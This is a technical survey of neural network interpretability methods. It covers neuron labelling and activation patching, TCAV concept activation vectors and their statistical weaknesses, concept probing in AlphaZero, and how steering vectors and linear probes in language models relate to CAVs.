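Their second test asked whether the model uses a neuron in the way its explanation implies. Take the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. With $M$ for the model, $b$ for the first prompt, $s$ for the second and $z$ for the activation of neuron $a$ on $s$, the requirement is

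$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $\tau$ reads off the relevant part of the output. This is activation patching on one neuron or a set of neurons.

Huang and colleagues used patching to test neuron explanations for common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, that covered 27% of all the explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a capital. For each concept, they patched the neurons whose explanations scored highest, starting with 1% of a layer and working up to all of it. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as patching randomly chosen neurons. For numbers, choosing neurons by their explanations worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations correlated most with the relevant words in the test prompts.

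They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way. That is a harsh requirement, because a neuron can contribute to an answer without determining it. The comparison with random neurons is fairer and gives stronger evidence against the explanations, because using them to choose which neurons to edit would work little better than picking at random. The neurons did matter as a group. In the first layer, the 20% that correlated best with a concept, over a thousand neurons, accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

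### Better labels, and more of them

Later systems improved how descriptions are written and scored. In 2024, Choi and others at Transluce, a research organisation, published a system that writes 20 descriptions of each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations, as judged by a smaller model trained for this task. They used it to label the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta.

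Even a well-written single description fits a polysemantic neuron poorly. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give each neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o first drafts broad explanations from the passages that activate the neuron most, then splits them into single conditions. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each one up to five times, guided by how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations.

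They applied this to four layers each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In every layer they took the 200 most often active neurons, which may not be typical. The average number of meanings per neuron ranged from 2.2 to 5.5 across models and layers, and the average score from 0.39 to 0.66. Rewriting raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10.

That gain is measured against the same system without the rewriting step. Liu and colleagues compare NeuronScope with the older Transluce system only through side-by-side examples. The number of meanings is also less reliable than it appears, because it is a count of groups of descriptions, which can overlap. For one neuron, the older system gave a list of American towns, most of them with a university. NeuronScope gave three meanings: the word "Rolla" (one of those towns), towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. These are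 one idea at three levels of generality. The objection of Huang and colleagues also applies to descriptions with higher scores, since a description can predict when a neuron is active without showing what the model uses it for.

### Neurons return as parts of circuits

By the time NeuronScope appeared, many researchers had switched from neurons to the directions learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly because circuits made of SAE directions seemed much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that much of this difference came from where earlier researchers had measured the neurons.

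In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP layer takes the numbers $x$ for one token and computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first step produces 14,336 neuron activations $h$. The second, called the down-projection, compresses them into 4,096 numbers $m$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the coordinates of $m$ as the "neurons".

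Only the entries of $h$ are neurons in the strict sense, because the non-linear function comes before the down-projection. Each entry of $m$ is a weighted sum of all the entries of $h$. Suppose only one neuron matters for a task, with an activation of 2 and output weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. It adds 1.0, −0.6 and 1.6 to three entries of $m$. In Llama, one neuron can affect thousands of entries, so even a very simple computation looks spread out when measured in $m$.

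Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, the task that Lakretz and colleagues had used, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored every neuron for its effect on the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the highest-scoring ones and set all the others to their average activation. If $m(C)$ is now the preference with only the circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ that of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference with every neuron at its average, then

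$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the right verb's logit exceeds the wrong verb's by 5 in the whole model, 1 in the fully averaged model and 4.6 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else intact. If the circuit is complete, this should shrink the gap at least as much as averaging the whole model does.

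Circuits made of entries of $h$ were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of $m$. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, the $h$ circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but a newer method, relevance patching, closed that gap. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, averaged over four types of sentence. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each word, so the number of different neurons may be below 200, out of about 459,000 MLP neurons in the model. Results for two Gemma models were similar.

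This removes one argument for preferring SAEs, at least for this kind of task. Neurons also have an advantage because they are part of the model itself, while an SAE only approximates a layer's activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. But agreement in sentences built from templates is a narrow test. Two hundred neurons are also hard for a person to interpret, and the connections between them are even harder. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between those neurons to get above 80% faithfulness.

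Faithfulness is a property of the whole set of neurons. A set can reproduce the model's behaviour even if no neuron in it has a meaning a person could state, and even if every neuron also has other functions on other texts. To learn about individual neurons, Arora and colleagues had to examine them separately, and the results were mixed.

One experiment supports interpreting neurons individually. Researchers asked Llama questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron that the Transluce system had labelled as responding to "is" in connection with state capitals. Changing that neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, in most of their 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but their test was stricter because it required a copied activation to produce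 one particular new answer. The label fits the neuron's role here, but for the Dallas question the researchers had picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful labels from the 257 in the circuit.

A neuron's label can differ greatly from its role in a task such as addition. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that affected the answer only when it ended in a certain digit. One neuron's score was higher for a sum ending in 1 than for a sum ending in another digit in 99.9% of pairs. Neurons in Llama can be negative or positive, so the Transluce system labels the two cases separately. Its label for this neuron's negative side describes the word "and" before lists. A neuron that helped with sums ending in 7 had a more closely related label, about years ending in 7 in texts about American presidents. Such labels come from the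 passages in ordinary text that activate a neuron most, and sums may be rare among them. The label "and" may be accurate for those passages, and the role in addition is accurate for the sums, but neither is enough to predict what the neuron does in other text.

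## How does TCAV test whether a concept matters to a model, and how reliable is it?

TCAV starts from a concept that the user has already chosen, such as stripes, whereas automatic neuron labeling starts from one part of a network and searches for words to describe it.

### From example pictures to a score

Kim and colleagues run two sets of pictures through the network, one showing the concept and one chosen at random, and record the activations of one layer $l$. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to this surface that points toward the concept's side.

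They then take every picture $x$ of a class, such as every zebra photograph, and compute how fast the class score would change if the activations moved along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the vector of the layer's activations, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

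Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and there are four zebra photographs:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative along the CAV | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | yes |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | yes |

The TCAV score is 3/4. The fourth photograph counts as much as the first, although its zebra score is far less sensitive to stripes. A class could score 1 if all its derivatives were positive but tiny. A photograph whose zebra score has saturated has a derivative of zero, which lowers the TCAV score as a negative one would. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes of the derivatives instead of their signs.

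Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. To screen out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A meaningless CAV is as likely to point one way as the other, and reversing the CAV in the example would turn its score from 3/4 into 1/4, so the scores of meaningless CAVs should average 0.5.

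With 500 runs, very weak effects also pass this test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 lies about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. The test varies only the random pictures, so it can't detect a poor choice of concept pictures. A CAV picks up whatever its example pictures have in common, even if the user didn't intend it. For example, Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because executives often wear suits.

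### Zebras, captions and eye disease

In two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, TCAV linked stripes to zebras, red to fire engines and huskies to dogsleds. It also linked the concept "female" to the class "apron", although neither network was trained with gender labels. Many of these results came from relative CAVs, for which a linear classifier separates one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random pictures.

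Most of these findings are plausible, but nobody knows for certain what the networks relied on. Kim and colleagues therefore designed a test with a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture. In one training set the word always matched the picture, and in the others it was wrong at different rates. Testing the networks on pictures without words showed how much each network relied on the picture itself.

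All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the captions were less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too. Fifty online workers who were shown saliency maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad identified the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

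This is good evidence that TCAV can compare two cues the user already has in mind. Later tests by Adebayo and colleagues showed that TCAV doesn't help a user who doesn't know what the cue is.

Kim and colleagues also studied a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, one type of aneurysm scored fairly high, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. This may explain why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would want the network to give this sign less weight. TCAV only measures sensitivity, so correcting this would require another method.

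### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

An image classifier learns from labels that people chose, so it may be unsurprising that it represents human concepts. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, instead learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in its network.

Software can compute many chess concepts for any position, so they didn't need example pictures. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as king safety, and wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its value from one layer's activations, with a penalty that favours using few of the layer's 16,384 activations. They repeated this for every layer and at many points during training.

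A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Predictions of Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on, once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps. Many other concepts became easier to predict after about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. As controls, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the concepts from the raw board position and to predict random numbers from the activations.

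At the tenth layer of the fully trained network, the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation included twelve where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did. In all twelve, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to include such captures because its search follows an exchange to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network sometimes has to evaluate a position halfway through one.

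These formulas show that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. They may also detect something that often accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that changing the position to remove one concept usually changes others.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether concept vectors affect AlphaZero's play, using chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme. Shifting the activations slightly towards a theme's vector made AlphaZero solve more of that theme's puzzles, and the gain was largest for the vectors that best detected their theme on new positions.

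Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that people might not know. AlphaZero considers many continuations of a game before it moves. For each new concept, they searched for a vector that scored the positions in AlphaZero's preferred continuation higher than those in worse ones. They kept a vector only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed vectors that were easier to reconstruct from human games than from AlphaZero's own.

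Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The share of their moves that matched AlphaZero's rose for all four:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each round had few puzzles, 12 for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, whose gain was one extra puzzle. All four studied puzzles chosen with concept vectors, so there is no comparison with players who studied other AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues had made that comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts or become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play. Schut and colleagues also note that the puzzles may have varied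 in difficulty.

### Noise from the random pictures

The same TCAV analysis can give a score of 0.7 on one run and 0.5 on the next, because each run uses different random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many cuts the variance to a tenth. They found the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text and combinations of images and text.

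However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose derivative is at or near zero. Suppose the earlier example includes a fifth photograph with a gradient of (0.6, −0.8), whose derivative along (0.8, 0.6) is exactly zero. If the estimated CAV is (0.81, 0.59), the derivative is about 0.014 and the TCAV score is 4/5. If it is (0.79, 0.61), the derivative is about −0.014 and the score is 3/5. A larger random set reduces the error in the CAV, but even a tiny error can make this derivative positive or negative, so the score can still switch between 3/5 and 4/5.

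They therefore recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. They recommend putting all the examples into one run if the goal is a stable CAV rather than a stable score.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, change the score instead. They replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

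$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S(x_i)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of pictures in the class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve steeper, and in the limit the score becomes the original count. One of their recommended settings divides each derivative by its standard error. Under their statistical assumptions, each picture then contributes the probability that its true derivative is positive.

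If the standard error is 0.2 for all four photographs in the table, they contribute about 1.00, 0.16, 1.00 and 0.76, for a score of 0.73. The derivative of 0.14 now counts for less than the derivative of 0.8, but only because it is uncertain. With a hundred times as many examples, the standard error would be about 0.02, and the derivative of 0.14 would again count almost fully. This setting therefore reduces noise but doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the class score.

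Schnoor and colleagues advise against dividing the examples among several runs, because each run then produces a noisier CAV and the average score moves towards 0.5. If a picture's derivative lies one standard error above zero when all the examples go into one CAV, the picture has an 84% chance of counting as positive. Splitting the examples among five runs lowers that chance to 67% in each run. This advice is compatible with Wenkmann and Garreau's, since averaging several runs stabilises the original count, while the gradual count is already stable with a single CAV.

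On photographs of birds, the new score varied less from run to run but ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the old one. A user who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most would therefore gain little from switching to the new score.

### Faults that more pictures won't fix

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Suppose the CAV for stripes is (1, 0), the CAV for dots is (0.8, 0.6), and the zebra score depends only on the first activation. The derivative is then 1 for stripes and 0.8 for dots, and both concepts get a perfect TCAV score. The significance test wouldn't detect this, because the overlap is the same in every run. Relative CAVs can help, but only if the user knows which concepts to compare.

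Wenkmann and Garreau cite 2025 work by Nicolson and others, who found this kind of entanglement and two further problems. One is that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers. That isn't always an error, since a network can compute something in one layer and discard it later. In AlphaZero, threats were easiest to predict from an early layer and much harder from later ones. But a user who tests only one layer can't tell whether another would give a different result.

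The other problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the picture. In a convolutional network, Kim and colleagues treat each channel at each position as a separate activation, so the classifier learns a separate weight for each one. If the stripes are always in the middle of the example pictures, the CAV may mostly represent stripes in the middle. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar risk in chess, where a formula for "the queen can be captured" might cover only the squares where this happens most often.

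The choice of concept pictures also matters. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and others showed in 2023 that CAVs trained for the same concept on different datasets can point in quite different directions.

Even with well-chosen pictures, the classifier can learn a direction that differs from the concept's. Suppose stripes raise the first of two activations and leave the second unchanged, but the same random noise affects both. The classifier can cancel the noise by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its CAV points along (1, −1). If the zebra score depends only on the second activation, TCAV will indicate that stripes lower the score, although they have no effect on it. In 2025, Pahde and others proposed using the difference between the two sets' average activations instead, which avoids this problem.

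That difference can still include other things that distinguish the two sets. In the bird photographs, some attributes are more common in certain species, so the direction for an attribute may partly represent those species. Schnoor and colleagues compared that direction with one that gave each species equal weight, and the two could produce considerably different scores. They stress that smoothing the count doesn't remove this kind of confounding.

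### Refuted or only noisy?

Both repairs reduce the random variation between runs. The other faults are systematic and can produce the same wrong result every time, so a significant TCAV score is not enough to show that the named concept matters to the model. The score supports only the narrower claim that small moves along one direction in one layer raise the class score for a certain share of the pictures.

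Showing that that direction represents the concept requires separate evidence. In the caption experiment, it evidently represented the concept well enough for TCAV to track which cue the networks used. The later studies show that a CAV can change with the layer, the example pictures and the concept's position, but they don't show that CAVs generally fail to represent their concepts. TCAV therefore remains usable for comparing concepts that a user already suspects matter to the model. A result that holds across several layers and several sets of concept pictures is much stronger evidence than a significance test on one set.

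## Are steering vectors and reading directions concept activation vectors under another name?

TCAV measures how a model's output would change if a layer's activations moved very slightly along a CAV. Researchers who steer language models actually move the activations, by adding a fixed direction called the steering vector as the model generates text. To detect a concept, they measure how far the activations already lie along a reading direction. This direction often comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations.

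Steering vectors and reading directions are mathematically very close to CAVs. It is harder to show that they came from CAVs, because several other lines of research had arrived at similar vectors.

### From a slope to a step

Steering replaces a layer's activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Let $g$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into an output such as the zebra score, and let $F(\alpha) = g(h + \alpha v)$. Then

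$$F'(0) = \nabla g(h) \cdot v, \qquad F(\alpha) - F(0) = \int_0^\alpha \nabla g(h + t v) \cdot v \, dt$$

The first expression is the derivative that TCAV computes for each input, counting how often it is positive. Kim and colleagues define it as the change in output divided by the size of the steering step, in the limit as the step shrinks to zero. The second expression gives the change in output from a step of finite size, which equals the steering strength times the average derivative along the step. Integrated gradients uses the same calculation on a path from a baseline to an input.

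The slope at zero can be misleading about the effect of a large step. If $F(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 1)$, the slope at zero is 0, but a step of 3 raises the output by 2. If $F(\alpha) = \alpha - \alpha^2/2$, the slope at zero is 1, but a step of 3 lowers the output by 1.5. In the second case, TCAV would count the input as one where the concept raises the output, although strong steering would lower it.

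Language models can also change their behaviour suddenly as the steering strength grows. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards personas such as a narcissist and asked it whether it would say certain things. They proposed that steering and examples of the persona in the prompt both add to the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. They tested their formula on steering strengths left out of the fitting. Across five personas, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

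Suppose the log-odds start at −6 and each unit of steering strength adds 2. The probability is then 0.2% without steering, 50% at a strength of 3 and 99.8% at a strength of 6. A linear extrapolation from the initial slope of the probability would predict less than 2% at a strength of 3. Extrapolating the log-odds would give the correct 50%, because their slope is constant. TCAV avoids part of this problem by using the class score rather than the probability, but the class score may not change linearly either.

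### Directions for reading and directions for steering

A linear probe's weight vector is a CAV in all but name. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes to separate true from false answers using the activations of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained one for each attention head, which is one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer. Each probe computes

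$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the head's activation vector and the sigmoid turns any number into a probability. TCAV users often fit the same kind of classifier. Scaled to length one, $\theta$ is a CAV whose examples are answers instead of pictures.

Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. Li and colleagues steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, adding $\alpha \sigma \theta$ to each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $\theta$. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%. Because a model can also score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment", they also measured how informative the answers were, and found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

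Li and colleagues also tried a second direction, the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. Many steering vectors are differences of means like this one. Researchers have computed CAVs this way too, and Wenkmann and Garreau trace that variant to work by Martin in 2019. Pahde and others define their CAV as the covariance of the activations with the concept label $y$, divided by the variance of $y$. When a share $q$ of the examples has the concept, this is

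$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{q(1-q)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{q(1-q)} = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the concept. Researchers on CAVs and researchers on steering therefore use the same two calculations.

The two calculations can give quite different directions. Suppose a concept raises the first of two activations by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged. Within each class, both activations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If they follow a normal distribution, the best linear classifier $w$ comes from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the difference of means $\delta$:

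$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The angle between $w$ and $\delta$ is about 39 degrees (cosine 0.78). The classifier reads the concept better because it cancels shared noise, as in the earlier example with stripes. The classes lie 1.67 standard deviations apart along $w$ but only 1 apart along $\delta$. If both classes are equally common, $w$ identifies 80% of the examples correctly and $\delta$ 69%.

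For steering, $\delta$ is better because adding it moves the average example without the concept exactly onto the average example with it. Adding (1, −0.8) also lowers the second activation, which the concept never does. If later layers use that activation for something else, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

The same applies to removing a concept by subtracting the activations' component along a direction. If that direction is $\delta$, the two class averages are equal afterwards. If it is $w$, they are still 0.62 apart, which means much of the concept remains.

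As with the bird photographs, the difference of means can lose this advantage if the examples also differ in other ways. For instance, most of the bald people in a set of photographs might be men.

### What happened when researchers compared them

The clearest results in favour of averages come from models that take images and text as input. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tried to make three such models report the wrong colour for the object in a photograph. To change red to blue, they removed the activations' component along the red vector and added the same amount of the blue vector. They obtained the vectors either from a probe or by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for each colour. The table shows how often the models reported the new colour in 300 attempts.

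| Source of the vector | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, cleaned up | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

For the middle row, Savietto and colleagues kept only the main directions in which the probe vectors varied. That made the probes the better choice for InternVL, so probes don't always steer badly.

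The comparison isn't entirely fair to probes, which may explain some of the gap. Savietto and colleagues trained the probes on pictures containing several coloured shapes but computed the averages from pictures with a single shape. Their probe also used the same vector to select which parts of the image to attend to, unlike the simple classifier in TCAV.

Researchers working on image classifiers had already used CAVs to change a model's behaviour. ClArC (class artifact compensation), which Anders and others published in 2022, targets artifacts such as a watermark that appears mostly in pictures of one class. One version finds a CAV for the artifact and, while the network runs, replaces the activations' component along it with the value typical of clean pictures. Another adds the artifact's direction to examples from every class during further training, so that the network learns to ignore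 it. The first version is a form of steering, although its purpose is to remove a concept rather than to strengthen one.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compared 16 ways of computing CAVs for this sort of removal. They worked with the final layer of three image models and removed a concept by subtracting the component along its unit vector $v$:

$$\bar{h} = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

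They then ran a small classifier on the altered activations. If the removal works perfectly, it has no effect on pictures without the concept, and the classifier gives a watermarked picture the same answer as its clean copy. The table compares the difference of means with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that the original TCAV software used.

| | SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
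| Faces: detecting the concept (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Faces: accuracy lost on pictures without the concept | 0.02 points | 15.3 points |
| Skin lesions: accuracy lost on pictures without the concept | 1.6 points | 9.0 points |
| Watermarks, first pair of classes: share of the damage left | 39% | 11% |
| Watermarks, second pair of classes: share of the damage left | 69% | 19% |

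The first three rows use one image model, and the last two use another. The skin results cover only four concepts and have wide margins of error.

The datasets probably explain much of the reversal. For the watermarks, Zaigrajew and colleagues used two copies of each picture that differed only in the watermark, so the difference of means contained little else. The face photographs had no such copies, and many attributes tend to occur together. On average, an attribute's difference of means had a cosine of 0.82 with that of the most similar attribute, compared with 0.17 for the SVM directions. Removing one attribute therefore removed much of another, and accuracy fell because the classifier's task was to tell men from women.

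One of the best methods for removing the watermark was bad at reading it. The method takes the main direction of variation among the differences between pairs of examples, and it comes from representation engineering, a programme for reading and controlling language models that Zou and others introduced in 2023. It left only 4% of the damage in the first pair of classes. The SVM and the difference of means each left at least 90% of the damage from blur or noise. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy at detecting a concept is not enough to choose a direction for steering.

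### Where the idea of steering came from

Researchers were adding meaningful directions to a model's vectors well before TCAV. In 2013, Mikolov and others showed that simple arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, could solve analogies. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", so adding the difference between "man" and "woman" to "queen" gives a vector close to "king". Bigelow and colleagues note the similarity between this arithmetic and steering by differences of means, and Saphra and Wiegreffe write that such analogies "left clear marks" on steering vectors.

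Kim and colleagues acknowledged these word vectors as earlier work. They also cited linear probes, which Alain and Bengio had applied to the layers of neural networks in 2016, and research that used concept directions in image generators. They presented their contribution as taking derivatives along such directions to measure how much a concept matters to a prediction. Researchers therefore already shared the idea of a concept direction when TCAV appeared.

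Researchers had also begun to intervene in language models. In 2018, Giulianelli and others used probes to improve how a language model kept track of whether a subject was singular or plural. In 2019, Dathathri and others adjusted a model's activations at every step to give its text a chosen property, such as a topic, which required repeated gradient calculations as the model generated text. In 2022, Subramani and others extracted fixed vectors that could change the style of a text, and in 2023 Turner and others computed steering vectors from contrasting prompts.

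Anyone claiming that steering researchers took their vectors from TCAV without acknowledging it would need to show both the borrowing and the missing credit. These five papers credit quite different sources:

| Paper | Earlier work it credits | Does it cite TCAV? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, on truthfulness | Linear probes, Dathathri, Subramani, Turner | Not in its review of related work |
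| Rajaram and colleagues, on image concepts in a language model | Linear probes, Giulianelli, Turner | No |
| Savietto and colleagues, on colours and shapes | Word vectors, linear probes, Turner | Yes, as the source of the term "concept vector" |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues, on removing concepts | Linear probes, Subramani, Zou | Yes, as the basis of both steering and concept removal |
| Wenkmann and Garreau, on the variability of CAVs | Subramani, Zou | Yes, with steering as one use of CAVs |

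The second row refers to Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), *Line of Sight*. Some researchers trace steering back to TCAV, while others give it a history that omits TCAV. Five papers are too few to show how common the omission is, and the last two study CAVs, so they could hardly leave TCAV out.

Li and colleagues must have known about TCAV when they left it uncredited, because two of them, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, had co-written the TCAV paper. Probes and earlier steering methods were the more direct sources for the paper by Li and colleagues, which may be why they didn't credit TCAV.

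People did complain about missing credit, but at least one of those complaints was not about TCAV. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a 2023 post by Yonatan Belinkov, a researcher on language models, about a paper by Zou, Hendrycks and others on controlling models through their internal representations. Belinkov welcomed the work but objected that it did not engage with about five years of research on the topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss his objection as part of a split between language researchers and newcomers to their field.

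The evidence suggests that reading directions and steering vectors are more likely to share an origin with CAVs than to derive from them. They use calculations that CAV researchers also use, so by that measure they are CAVs under other names. These steering methods don't use the TCAV score, since none of them needs to count the inputs in a class that have positive derivatives.

### What changed in language models, and which faults came back

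TCAV needs a class score it can differentiate, while steering works on open-ended text and on behaviours that no output neuron represents, such as refusing a request. Steering also lets researchers observe the effect of a large change instead of inferring it from a slope. Li and colleagues measured side effects too, by checking how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text. But they had to choose the steering strength by trial and error, which TCAV does not require.

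A real intervention can also show that a readable concept has no influence at a particular layer. Rajaram and colleagues studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that takes in images. Linear probes identified a picture's contents from activations throughout the model about as accurately as dedicated image classifiers. Yet steering the image's activations had less effect in later layers, and setting them all to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. The derivatives there would presumably be close to zero, but a TCAV score could still be high because it ignores their size.

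Steering brought back the problem that a concept can push different inputs in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites work by Tan and others in which steering had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. The share of inputs on which steering works as intended is equivalent to a TCAV score for a step of finite size, and reporting only the average effect hides this share.

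Braun looked for what affects the reliability of steering, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each training example is a pair of texts, one showing the behaviour and one not, and the steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs for one behaviour give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and two pairs for another give (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both averages are (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine of nearly 1 with the steering vector for the first behaviour, but 0.32 for the second, so the second vector is a poor match for both of its examples.

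Steering also worked better when the texts with and without the behaviour lay further apart along the vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction is too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour. A CAV also assumes that a single direction can capture a concept.

Changing the wording of the training prompts gave clearly different steering vectors for the same behaviour, yet they worked about equally well. CAVs for one concept can also point in different directions when they come from different datasets, which is an old complaint about TCAV. This difference alone doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because several directions may have the same effect on the model. TCAV users would need to compare the resulting scores as well as the angles between the vectors.

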